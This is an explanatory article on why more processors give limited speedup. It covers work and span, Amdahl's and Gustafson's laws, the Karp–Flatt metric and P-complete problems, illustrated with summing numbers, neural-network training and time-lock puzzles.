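# The limits of parallel computing: why more processors do not give unlimited speedup

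## Processors, operations and delays: the basic terms

Parallel computing means using many processors at the same time on one job. A processor is a unit that carries out instructions one after another. Almost every modern machine has several, from the handful in a phone to the many in a data center that trains AI models. According to Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training such a model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

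Ideally, if one processor needs time $T$ for a job, $p$ processors will need $T/p$. Burch (2009) points out in *Introduction to parallel & distributed algorithms* that this is rarely fully achievable, because the processors almost always lose some time coordinating. For some problems, it is hard to see how extra processors would help at all. How far the actual time exceeds $T/p$ depends on the job and on the connections between the processors, and a very small example can show both effects.

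### Adding up a million numbers

To sum a list of a million numbers, a single processor adds the second number to the first, the third to that total, and so on, for 999,999 additions. Each addition is one FLOP (floating-point operation), an arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations a machine does per second. The two terms look similar and are easy to confuse, but they differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour.

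A thousand processors can split the list, each adding up a thousand numbers in 999 steps, all at the same time. Burch describes several ways to combine the thousand partial sums. In the most obvious one, every other processor sends its partial sum to the first, which adds them one by one in a loop. This takes 999 more steps, for a total of 1,998. A second program takes just as long, though it looks quicker because it has no such loop. The last processor in the row passes its partial sum to the one before it, which adds its own and passes the result on, so each addition has to wait for the previous one.

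The better way is to combine the sums in pairs. Half the processors each send their sum to a partner at the same time, so only 500 sums remain after one step. The next two steps leave 250 and then 125, and after ten steps there is one. The whole job takes 1,009 steps.

Speedup is the time a job takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on several. Here it is 991 if the processors combine their sums in pairs and 500 if the first processor combines them all itself. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of processors. It counts only additions and assumes that passing results between processors takes no time.

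| Processors | Steps, sums combined one by one | Speedup | Steps, sums combined in pairs | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,008 | 10 | 100,003 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,998 | 500 | 1,009 | 991 |
| 10,000 | 10,098 | 99 | 113 | 8,850 |
| 100,000 | 100,008 | 10 | 26 | 38,460 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 2 | 20 | 50,000 |

With the one-by-one method, a hundred thousand processors do no better than ten, because the queue at the end grows faster than the individual shares shrink. Every case in the table takes 999,999 additions, and only their order differs.

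Computer scientists call the total number of operations a job needs its work. Its span is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding a million numbers one at a time to a running total takes 999,999 additions, each of which needs the previous result, so the work and the span are both 999,999. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs until one remains, reduces the span to 20 but still takes 999,999 additions.

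Adding a million numbers takes at least 20 rounds if each addition combines two numbers. De Wolff gives the proof in *Work & Span*, a set of lecture slides. After one round, a value can depend on at most two of the original numbers, after two rounds on at most four, and after $i$ rounds on at most $2^i$. The full sum depends on all million numbers, and $2^{19}$ is only 524,288, so 19 rounds are not enough.

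Work and span together nearly fix the running time. If $W$ is the work, $D$ the span and $T$ the time on $P$ processors, with one operation per step, then de Wolff's slides give

$$\max\left(\frac{W}{P},\, D\right) \;\leq\; T \;\leq\; \frac{W}{P} + D$$

The left side holds because $P$ processors can do at most $P$ operations per step and adding processors cannot shorten the chain. The right side holds for any schedule in which no processor idles while an operation is ready for it. In each step, either all $P$ processors are busy, which can happen at most $W/P$ times, or every ready operation gets done, which shortens the remaining chain by one. For a thousand processors and a million numbers, the bounds are 1,000 and 1,020 steps.

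Blelloch, Dhulipala and Sun (2023), in *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms*, call the ratio $W/D$ the parallelism of a computation, which is roughly the number of processors it can use effectively. For the sum, it is about 50,000, which is also the maximum speedup. The table shows the speedup approaching this limit, as going from 100,000 to 500,000 processors raises it by less than a third. Processors beyond 500,000 do not help at all, as lecture slides from the University of Washington (2012) note for the general case, because each addition uses two numbers and no pairs are left to assign. Amdahl's law derives a similar limit from the share of a job's running time that cannot overlap with anything else.

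All of this concerns finishing one job sooner, which is much harder than finishing more jobs per hour. Given a thousand separate lists, a thousand processors can take one each and work without exchanging data. Together they finish a thousand times as many lists per hour as one processor would, but each list still takes as long as it would on one processor. Whether that matters depends on how the answer will be used. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives the example of tomorrow's weather forecast, which is worthless if it takes 24 hours to compute and valuable if it takes 12. A machine's total FLOP/s is a fair guide to how many independent jobs it can do in a day, but a much poorer guide to how soon it will finish any one of them.

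### Chips, clusters and the cost of an exchange

A chip is the physical piece of silicon, and today it usually holds many processors, or cores. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does much of the world's AI computing, can hold thousands. De Wolff counts 16,384 cores on a card from Nvidia's RTX 4090 series. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter in Google DeepMind's 2025 textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, lists a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit (two-byte) numbers for the H100, an Nvidia chip for data centres. Such chips usually reach only 80 to 85% of the claimed peak in practice, according to the chapter.

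At the full rate, a million additions would take about one nanosecond, a billionth of a second. But the chip first has to fetch the numbers from its memory, and reading two million bytes at the H100's 3.35 trillion bytes per second takes about 600 nanoseconds. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the full rate applies to multiplying large tables of numbers, and plain additions run more slowly. Still, a job that does so little arithmetic on each number it reads will leave most of the chip idle.

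A cluster is a set of separate computers, typically in one room, connected by a network. Each computer has its own memory, so a processor in one cannot directly read what a processor in another has calculated and has to wait for a message. Burch notes that passing messages is much slower than sharing memory, but that it is cheaper and works better with large numbers of processors, which is why most large systems rely on it.

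Two quantities determine how long a message takes. Latency is the delay before a message or a result arrives, however small it is. Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second once data are flowing. As a first approximation,

$$\text{transfer time} = \text{latency} + \frac{\text{amount of data}}{\text{bandwidth}}$$

Suppose the link between two chips carries 45 billion bytes per second, a figure that How To Scale Your Model uses in one of its exercises, and has a latency of one microsecond (a millionth of a second). Sending all million numbers across takes about 45 microseconds, and doubling the bandwidth would cut that to about 23. Sending one partial sum takes about one microsecond on either link, because almost all of that time is latency. The thousand processors have to exchange partial sums, so more bandwidth would not help them.

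Even inside a single computer, the delay can be much longer than the arithmetic. The Berkeley report *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research* gives the time for a visit to main memory on mid-2000s processors as up to 200 ticks of the processor's clock, 50 times the four ticks needed for a multiplication. If each handover in the running example takes as long as 50 additions, a thousand processors need 1,509 steps instead of 1,009, and the speedup falls from 991 to 663. Ten thousand processors raise the speedup to 1,230, but a hundred thousand lower it to about 1,140, because three more rounds of handovers take more time than the shorter lists save. Delay can therefore limit the number of useful processors well before the span does.

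### Why computing turned to parallel hardware

For decades most programmers could ignore all this because processors kept getting faster. A processor's steps are timed by a clock, and its clock speed is the number of ticks per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion ticks per second. A faster clock shortens every step, including those that have to wait for one another, so an old program runs faster unchanged. The National Research Council found that processor performance on standard tests improved by more than 50% a year until about 2004, or about a hundredfold in ten years. Rising clock speed was a major part of that improvement.

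Processor clock speeds then stalled, a change that Sutter (2004), in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, dated to the beginning of 2003. Intel's chips had reached 2 GHz in August 2001, and the earlier trend would have produced a 10 GHz chip by early 2005. Instead, Intel was selling 3.4 GHz chips, and in autumn 2004 it abandoned its plans for a 4 GHz one. Sutter attributed the stall to heat, power consumption and leaking current. The National Research Council names power as the principal reason.

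Manufacturers could still fit more and more transistors on a chip, and they used them to add cores. In *The New Landscape of Computer Architecture*, Shalf (2007) summarized the industry's response as doubling the number of cores, rather than the clock frequency, every 18 months.

Extra cores were less useful to programmers than faster clocks. Sutter warned that two 3 GHz cores do not make a 6 GHz processor, since the cores spend time keeping their copies of the data consistent and a program written as one chain of steps can use only one of them. Extra cores divide the work but, unlike a faster clock, do not reduce the time needed to complete the span.

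### The arithmetic of a neural network

Large AI models are neural networks, and most of their arithmetic consists of sums much like the one above.

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages called layers. To produce each output number, a simple layer multiplies every input number by a weight, which is a stored number adjusted during training, and adds up the products. It then usually applies a fixed rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. A layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, roughly the width found in large language models, has 64 million weights and does about 128 million FLOP per run, because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. All 8,000 outputs can be computed at the same time, and if the additions are done in pairs, the longest chain is only about 14 steps. But the next layer cannot start until it has those outputs, so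 a hundred such layers in a row have a span of around 1,400 steps, for a total of 12.8 billion operations. Real layers are more complicated, but they also combine a lot of work with a short chain.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able". Each token enters the network as a list of numbers. Engineers measure the amount of training text and the length of an answer in tokens.

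Training is a long series of gradient steps, each of which updates the network's weights once. In each step, the network predicts the next token at every position in a sample of text. The training program compares these predictions with the real text and works out, for every weight, how much a small change would raise or lower the error. These slopes make up the gradient, and the program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The batch size is the number of tokens used in one step. How To Scale Your Model gives an example with 512 passages of 4,096 tokens on 128 GPUs, which is about two million tokens in total and 16,000 per GPU. The GPUs can process their shares simultaneously because they all start from the same weights. But each GPU produces only a partial sum for every weight, and the GPUs have to add these sums up across the whole group (an all-reduce) before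 the weights can be updated. The next step uses the updated weights, so it can't start until the update is finished.

A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers in order. Each gradient step in training begins with a forward pass, while using the finished model requires only forward passes. In each pass, the network takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software then picks one and appends it, and the next pass takes in the longer text. In this basic procedure, an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes, one after another, each of which must go through the layers in order.

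How much extra processors can help depends on which steps must wait for the results of others and how long those results take to arrive. This holds for a language model as well as for the sum of a million numbers.

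## How the sequential part of a job limits its speedup

Timing a large program is much easier than finding its span, which requires tracing which operation needs which result. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one processor, and 5 of those minutes go to steps that nothing else can run alongside, such as reading a file that the rest of the job depends on. The job's serial fraction, the share of its running time spent on such steps, is then 5%. Assume that any number of processors can share the other 95 minutes of work evenly.

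Ten processors cut the 95 minutes to 9.5, but the 5 minutes remain. The job takes 14.5 minutes, a speedup of 6.9. More generally, let $s$ be the serial fraction and $p$ the number of processors, and count the time on one processor as 1. The serial part still takes $s$ and the rest takes $(1-s)/p$, so the speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{s + \dfrac{1-s}{p}}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl. As $p$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches $1/s$, which is 20 for this job.

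| Processors | Serial part (minutes) | Shared part (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.95 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.095 | 5.095 | 19.6 |

With only 19 processors, the job reaches a speedup of 10, half its limit. Going from 100 processors to 1,000 saves 51 seconds. If a programmer made half of the serial part parallel, 100 processors would finish in about 3.5 minutes, much sooner than 1,000 processors running the original program.

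### What Amdahl argued

Amdahl (1967) does not contain this formula. The editors of a 2007 reprint note that the paper has no equations and only one figure. In it, Amdahl defended the single fast processor against a decade of predictions that computers could advance only by linking many processors together.

Amdahl's main evidence was a count of instructions. In production runs, about 40% of the instructions went to what he called data management housekeeping, and this share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the share, but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third. Since the housekeeping appeared to be sequential, he put the upper limit on speed at five to seven times the sequential rate. The formula $1/s$ gives roughly the same range for serial fractions $s$ of 20% and 13%, which are a half and a third of 40%.

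He also argued that real physics problems are less regular than the grids that suited the parallel machines of the time. Boundaries are uneven, materials vary from place to place, and some effects spread faster than others. He estimated that these complications made a parallel machine about three to ten times slower than on a simplified version of the problem.

Amdahl then compared three designs with about the same amount of hardware, one of which had 32 arithmetic units following a single stream of instructions. He expected housekeeping to make up about 25% of a typical program, and 10% of the problem's own operations to have to run in sequence. With around a third of the work serial, the formula gives a speedup of less than three for 32 units.

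The 40% described the programs of the time, and the claim that housekeeping had to be sequential was Amdahl's judgement rather than a measurement. His case against multiple processors also depended on a more powerful single system being a better alternative. Using a survey of computer prices and performance by Kenneth Knight of Stanford, he argued that performance rose with the square of cost. Doubling the hardware in a single system could therefore quadruple its performance, although he admitted that it was hard to know how to use the extra hardware. Two processors sharing a memory would give only about 1.8 times the performance of one. Clock speeds stalled in the early 2000s, and buyers can no longer count on getting a much faster single processor.

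### Letting the problem grow

In 1985 the computer scientist Alan Karp heard at a conference about machines with 1,000 and 4,000 processors, and a proposed one with a million. He doubted that they were the best way to do general scientific computing, and he offered $100 to the first person to show a speedup of at least 200 on complete scientific programs. Dongarra, Karp and Kennedy report in *The Gordon Bell Awards for 1987* that Robert Benner, John Gustafson and Gary Montry of Sandia National Laboratories met the challenge with a 1,024-processor machine. The three also won the Gordon Bell Award for parallel computing, whose judges had expected a winning speedup of 50 or less.

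The Sandia team ran each of its three programs on all 1,024 processors with two problem sizes. One problem was small enough for a single processor, and the other was 1,024 times larger, so that each processor had as much work as the single processor had handled before. The table uses the figures from Dongarra and colleagues.

| Program | Speedup, same problem | Small problem on 1 processor | Large problem on 1,024 processors | Speedup, large problem |
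|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress in a beam | 452 | 1,614 s | 1,619 s | 1,021 |
| Surface waves passing barriers | 637 | 12,780 s | 12,824 s | 1,020 |
| Unstable fluid flow | 519 | 28,039 s | 28,258 s | 1,016 |

The team's journal article, *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988), gives slightly different speedup ranges, 502 to 637 for the small problems and 1,009 to 1,020 for the large ones.

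Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, argued that speedup should be tested on large problems. Outside academic research, he wrote, people do not run a fixed problem on various numbers of processors. When they get a more powerful machine, they use a finer grid or add detail until the job fills the time available. Running time therefore stays about the same while the problem grows. As a first approximation, the serial parts, such as loading the program, do not grow with the problem.

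This reasoning leads to a different formula, which Gustafson credits to his colleague E. Barsis. Let $s'$ be the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine, and count that running time as 1. One processor would need $s'$ for the serial part and $(1-s')p$ for everything else, so

$$S = s' + (1-s')\,p = p - s'(p-1)$$

Gustafson's law gives the scaled speedup. For a serial share of 5% and 1,000 processors, the scaled speedup is 950, whereas Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 19.6.

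The two laws do not contradict each other, because the 5% is a share of the one-processor running time in Amdahl's law and of the parallel running time in Gustafson's. If a job takes 100 minutes on 1,000 processors and 5 of those minutes are serial, one processor would need 5 minutes for the serial part and 95,000 for the rest. Its serial fraction on one processor would be only about 0.005%. With that value of $s$, Amdahl's law also gives a speedup of 950.

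In his letter, Gustafson seems to confuse the serial share of running time on the parallel machine with the serial share on a single processor. He gives the serial fraction of the Sandia programs as 0.4 to 0.8% and asks how they could reach speedups above 1,000 when Amdahl's law predicts only about 110 to 200. But 0.4 to 0.8% is close to the parallel-machine share that his own formula implies. Amdahl's law uses the single-processor share, which Gustafson and colleagues put at 3 to 10 parts per million for the large problems. With those values, the law also gives speedups above 1,000. For the small problems they found a single-processor share of 0.06 to 0.1%, which matches the speedups of 502 to 637.

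Textbooks call the fixed-size case strong scaling and the growing-size case weak scaling. The textbook chapter *Limits of Parallelism and Scaling* gives an example with a scaled speedup of 4.2, which means that the program does 4.2 times as much work in the same time, not that the original job finishes 4.2 times sooner.

No one timed the large Sandia problems on one processor. The large wave problem needed 340 megabytes for its data, and each processor had only half a megabyte. The team instead measured how much time the processors spent on work that a single processor would not have to do. In their example, this came to 40 seconds out of 10,000, so they estimated the speedup as 99.6% of 1,024, or about 1,020. Dongarra and colleagues report that the team checked this method and found it accurate to within a few percent.

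A larger problem can also have a longer span. The wave program advances in time steps, each of which depends on the result of the previous one, and a finer grid requires shorter steps. The large problem had a grid 32 times finer in each direction, but the team kept the number of steps the same to isolate the overhead, so the large run simulated only 1/32 as much time. Simulating the same length of time would take 32 times as many steps, or nearly five days instead of three and a half hours. The speedup over a single processor would still be 1,020, but the running time would no longer be constant.

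### Limits from work and span

Both laws divide a job into a part that occupies one processor and a part that occupies all of them. In many jobs there are also stretches where, say, three or fifty operations can run at once. The bounds from the work $W$ and the span $D$ allow for these. As with the sum of a million numbers, the running time $T$ on $p$ processors is at least $W/p$ and at least $D$, limits that Wenzel (2020), in *Performance Metrics*, calls the work law and the span law. For the upper limit, Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, published in 1974, gives a slightly tighter value than $W/p + D$:

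$$T \;\leq\; D + \frac{W-D}{p}$$

Brent's proof starts with a machine that has as many processors as it can use and finishes in $D$ rounds. If round $i$ contains $w_i$ operations, then $p$ processors can do them in $w_i/p$ steps, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds at most $(p-1)/p$ of a step per round. The total over all rounds is therefore at most $W/p + D(p-1)/p$, which is the upper limit above.

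One of Wenzel's examples has 18 tasks, and the longest chain contains 9 that must run one after another. If each task takes a minute, three processors need at least 9 minutes to finish the job and at most $9 + 9/3 = 12$. One processor would need 18 minutes, so the speedup is between 1.5 and 2. Adding more processors can bring the time closer to 9 minutes but not below it.

Dividing $W$ by Brent's upper limit, and writing $s$ for $D/W$, gives the same formula as Amdahl's law, $1/(s + (1-s)/p)$, but here it is a minimum speedup. A job whose span is 5% of its work can reach a speedup of at least 16.8 on 100 processors, and its maximum is 20. It may do better than 16.8 because other operations can run alongside the longest chain, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that nothing runs alongside the serial part.

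### Estimating the serial fraction from measured times

Programmers often know the speedup of a program but not its serial fraction. Karp and Flatt (1990), in *Measuring parallel processor performance*, proposed a way to estimate it, and tried it out on results that included those of the Gordon Bell winners. Their metric, $e$, is the serial fraction that would explain a measured speedup $S$ if Amdahl's law held exactly:

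$$e = \frac{\dfrac{1}{S} - \dfrac{1}{p}}{1 - \dfrac{1}{p}}$$

For the 100-minute job on ten processors, $e$ is $(0.145 - 0.1)/0.9$, or 5%, as it should be. If a fixed serial part is the only obstacle, $e$ is the same for any number of processors. If $e$ rises, some other loss grows with the number of processors, such as time spent waiting for messages or for a processor with too large a share of the work.

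Adding a million numbers produces such a rise if each handover between processors takes as long as 50 additions, but the small wave problem at Sandia behaves differently.

| Job | Processors | Speedup | Estimated serial fraction $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of a million numbers | 1,000 | 663 | 0.051% |
| | 10,000 | 1,230 | 0.071% |
| | 100,000 | 1,140 | 0.087% |
| Sandia wave program, small problem | 64 | 62 | 0.051% |
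| | 256 | 226 | 0.052% |
| | 1,024 | 637 | 0.059% |

When processors share the work of computing the sum, each tenfold increase in their number adds three or four rounds of handovers, which raises $e$. Someone who timed only the run on 1,000 processors and assumed that $e$ stayed constant would predict a speedup of about 1,900 on 100,000 processors, but the actual speedup is 1,140.

According to the breakdown by Gustafson and colleagues, slower arithmetic caused most of the wave program's lost time, although the program's almost flat estimate looks like the effect of a fixed serial part. On 1,024 processors the program took 20 seconds instead of the ideal 12.5, and slower arithmetic accounted for 4.2 of the 7.5 lost seconds. Each processor had a patch of only 6 by 6 grid points, so it spent more of its time starting short loops. All the processors lost this time simultaneously, so no step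 was waiting for another. The metric therefore helps predict how a program will behave with more processors, but it does not show the cause of a loss.

### What the laws leave out

All these formulas assume a fixed algorithm, but a different algorithm may have a much smaller serial part. At Sandia, loading a small program onto 512 processors one after another took 61 seconds. When processors that already had a copy passed it on to others, loading took 1.3 seconds. A programmer who had timed only the slower method would have counted about a minute of serial time, even though nearly all of it was avoidable.

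Deeply nested brackets in an arithmetic expression can force a computer to work from the innermost bracket outwards, one operation at a time. Brent proved that a computer can rearrange any expression of $n$ numbers, each used once, so that $p$ processors need at most $4\log_2 n + 10(n-1)/p$ steps. For a million numbers and a thousand processors, that is about 10,080 steps instead of 999,999. The rearranged expression can require up to ten times as many operations, so the guaranteed speedup is only about 99. Rearranging can also increase rounding errors in some expressions that involve division. For some other problems, nobody knows of a rearrangement that gives a short span.

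The laws also leave out the memory that comes with extra processors. A job that is too big for one processor's memory may run slowly there because of the memory shortage rather than the arithmetic, which inflates the measured speedup. Karp's rules for the $100 prize therefore barred contestants from giving the single-processor run too little memory.

None of these formulas has a term for communication, and Brent says that he ignores it. On the Sandia machine, starting a message took about as long as 25 to 50 arithmetic operations. With delays like these, adding a processor can make a job slower, which never happens under Amdahl's law.

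## Which problems resist being split among processors

A job's long span may come from the program, as with the nested brackets that Brent rearranged, or from the problem itself. One short-span algorithm is enough to prove that a problem has a short span. Proving that no such algorithm exists is much harder, and for most problems that seem to need a long chain of steps, nobody has done it.

### Trying every key

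The easiest jobs to split have parts that do not depend on each other. Suppose someone tries to read an encrypted message by testing every possible key. A key of $k$ bits (zeros or ones) has $2^k$ possible values, and no test depends on the result of another. A thousand processors can each test a thousandth of the keys and finish almost exactly a thousand times faster than one processor would.

This near-perfect speedup helps little against longer keys, because every extra bit doubles the number of keys. A thousand is roughly $2^{10}$, so a thousand times as many processors can search keys only about ten bits longer in the same time. The table's figures are based on an assumed rate of a billion keys per second for each chip.

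| Chips | Longest key they can search completely in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54 bits |
| 1,000 | 64 bits |
| 1 million | 74 bits |
| 1 billion | 84 bits |

Searching all 128-bit keys in a year would take about $10^{22}$ such chips. The search has a tiny span, but the amount of work is the obstacle. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many machine-learning tasks need longer chains of computation, not just more processors, but note that exponential work is the main difficulty in problems like this one.

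### Running totals and merging

The running totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 3, 6 and 10. For a million numbers, the obvious program needs the same long chain of additions as summing them one by one. Processors could instead compute each total separately by adding numbers in pairs. This takes only about 20 rounds, but the work grows with the square of the list's length (Westrick, 2025, *Lecture 3 Notes*), reaching about 500 billion additions for a million numbers.

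A better method reuses the sums of pairs. The table shows this method on the numbers from 1 to 8, an example from lecture slides at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The numbers that change in each round are in bold.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Round 1 | 1 | **3** | 3 | **7** | 5 | **11** | 7 | **15** |
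| Round 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | **10** | 5 | 11 | 7 | **26** |
| Round 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 7 | **36** |
| Round 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5 | **21** | 7 | 36 |
| Round 5 | 1 | 3 | **6** | 10 | **15** | 21 | **28** | 36 |

In round 1, every second position adds the number immediately to its left. In round 2, positions 4 and 8 add the number two places to their left, and in round 3, position 8 adds the number four places to its left. Position 8 now holds the sum of the whole list, and positions 1, 2 and 4 also hold their final totals. In round 4, position 6, which holds 5 + 6, adds the total up to position 4, which is 10. In round 5, positions 3, 5 and 7 each add the final total immediately to their left.

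The method takes 11 additions in five rounds, compared with seven additions in seven rounds for the obvious program. For $2^{20}$ numbers, a little over a million, the method takes about 2.1 million additions in 39 rounds.

With fewer processors, each can take a block of the list, as MIT's *Lecture 03 Parallel Prefix* describes. Each processor first computes the running totals of its own block. The processors then compute the running totals of the block sums by the method in the table. Finally, each processor adds the sum of all earlier blocks to its own running totals. A thousand processors need about 2,020 steps for a million numbers, a speedup of about 495. This is half the speedup for a single sum, because nearly every number now takes part in two additions.

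The method works for any operation in which the grouping does not matter, just as $(a+b)+c$ equals $a+(b+c)$. Westrick uses this to solve linear recurrences. A recurrence computes each value in a sequence from the previous one, and a linear recurrence only multiplies the previous value by a number and adds another. Suppose one step doubles a value and adds 3, and the next multiplies the result by 5 and adds 1. Together, the two steps multiply the original value by 10 and add 16, which is a step of the same kind. Processors can therefore combine the steps in pairs before computing any of the values.

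Merging two sorted lists also seems to require steps that run in order. The usual program repeatedly compares the smallest unused number in each list and moves the smaller one to the output. Giving one processor the first halves of both lists and another the second halves would not work, because every number in one list might be larger than every number in the other.

Green, Odeh and Birk (2014), in *Merge Path*, divide the output into equal parts instead. One of their examples merges these lists:

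- 17, 29, 35, 73, 86, 90, 95, 99
- 3, 5, 12, 22, 45, 64, 69, 82

If two processors share the job of merging two sorted lists, the second has to produce the upper eight numbers of the output, so it must find out how many of the lower eight come from each list. A split is correct if the last number taken from each list is no larger than the next number in the other. Taking four from each list fails because the fourth number in the first list, 73, is larger than the fifth in the second, 45. Taking two from the first list and six from the second fails because the sixth number in the second list, 64, is larger than the third in the first, 35. Taking three from the first and five from the second is correct, so the second processor can start at 73 in the first list and 64 in the second without waiting for the first processor to finish.

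For two lists of a million numbers each, every processor needs about 20 such trials to find its starting point. A thousand processors then produce 2,000 numbers each, so the merge takes about 2,020 steps instead of two million. On real machines, Green and colleagues measured a speedup of about 11.7 on 12 cores. On 40 cores they measured about 28 for large lists, or 32 when the processors did not write the result back to main memory.

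### The class NC

Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the required time grows with the input length $n$. A problem is in the class P if one processor can solve it in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. It is in the class NC ("Nick's class", after Nicholas Pippenger) if parallel processors can solve it in polylogarithmic time, meaning at most a fixed power of $\log n$, and the number of processors needed is at most a fixed power of $n$.

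For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, an example given in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), $\log_2 n$ is 16 to 20 and its square is 256 to 400. Sums, running totals and merging are all in NC.

Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of all the others in turn. Most theorists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, but this has not been proved. Their evidence comes from P-complete problems. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it, so a fast parallel solution to any P-complete problem would give one for every problem in P. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) describes these as the hardest problems in P and notes that all of them appear to lack highly parallel solutions.

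### The Circuit Value Problem

The Circuit Value Problem is the standard example of a P-complete problem. The input is a description of a circuit of logic gates and the bits that enter it, and the task is to find the bit that comes out. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

Suppose the input bits are $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 1$. Gate 1 computes $a$ AND $b$, which is 0. Gate 2 applies NOT to that and outputs 1. Gate 3 computes gate 2 AND $c$, which is 1, and gate 4 computes gate 1 OR gate 3, which is 1. One processor can evaluate any circuit like this by listing the gates so that each comes after those it depends on, then computing them in that order.

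Many processors can evaluate a wide, shallow circuit quickly because all gates whose inputs are ready can run at once. Circuits are difficult to split when their longest chain of gates, each needing the previous one's output, grows with the total number of gates. Even a long chain may have a shortcut. For example, a row of a million NOT gates flips its input an even number of times, so the output equals the input. But no one knows of a shortcut that works for every circuit.

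In 1975, Richard Ladner proved that the problem is P-complete. His proof uses the fact that a Turing machine can solve any problem in P in $T$ steps, where $T$ is a fixed power of $n$. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one memory cell at a time and then moves to a neighbouring cell. Its run can be recorded in a table with one row for each step, showing the contents of all the cells and the state of the machine. The machine can visit only about $T$ cells in $T$ steps, so the table has at most about $T^2$ entries.

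Each entry depends only on the entries for the same cell and its two neighbours in the row before, so a small, fixed group of gates can compute it. One copy of this group for every entry, connected to the copies in the row before, makes a circuit that outputs the program's answer. Because the copies are identical and the wiring is regular, many processors can write out the whole circuit at the same time.

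Suppose someone found a method that evaluates any circuit in polylogarithmic time. An input of 1,000 bits and a program of a million steps would give a circuit of about $10^{12}$ groups of gates. The base-2 logarithm of $10^{12}$ is about 40, so if the number of rounds were the square of the logarithm, the method would need roughly 1,600 rounds instead of a million steps. The same translation works for every problem in P, so NC would equal P. Therefore, if NC and P are different, no such method exists for the Circuit Value Problem.

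### Rule 110

A P-complete problem can be much simpler to state than a circuit. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all change together in steps. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. Starting from a single 1, the first rows are:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 |
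| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 1 1 |

The problem is to predict the state of one cell after $N$ steps. Rule 110 can simulate any computer with a suitable starting row, and Damien Woods and Turlough Neary showed that it can do so without an exponential slowdown. A fast parallel method for predicting its cells would therefore give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. Liu and colleagues point out that many other cellular automata are also P-complete, and that even billiard balls bouncing off walls can simulate any computer.

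Other rules that look just as sequential are easy to predict. In one such rule, each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start, so one comparison per cell replaces all 1,024 steps.

### Repeated squaring and time-lock puzzles

Designers sometimes want a long chain of steps that must be done in order. In 1996, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed time-lock puzzles, which are meant to keep a message secret until a later time. The sender locks the message with a number that anyone can compute, but only after a long calculation that extra processors should not shorten much.

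The calculation starts with 2 and repeatedly squares it, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $n$. If $n$ is 253, the first ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. Each squaring needs the previous remainder. Combining steps in pairs, which works for a linear recurrence, does not help here, because two squarings combine into a fourth power, which still takes two squarings to compute.

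The person who sets the puzzle has a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Since 253 is 11 × 23, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 10 × 22 = 220 powers. The setter can subtract 220 from 1,024 four times and compute $2^{144}$ instead, which is $2^{128} \times 2^{16}$. These two powers leave remainders of 36 and 9, and their product, 324, leaves a remainder of 71. However many squarings the puzzle requires, the reduced exponent stays below 220. A solver who knows only $n$ has to find its two prime factors to use the shortcut, which is easy for 253 but far beyond any known computation for a well-chosen number of 600 digits.

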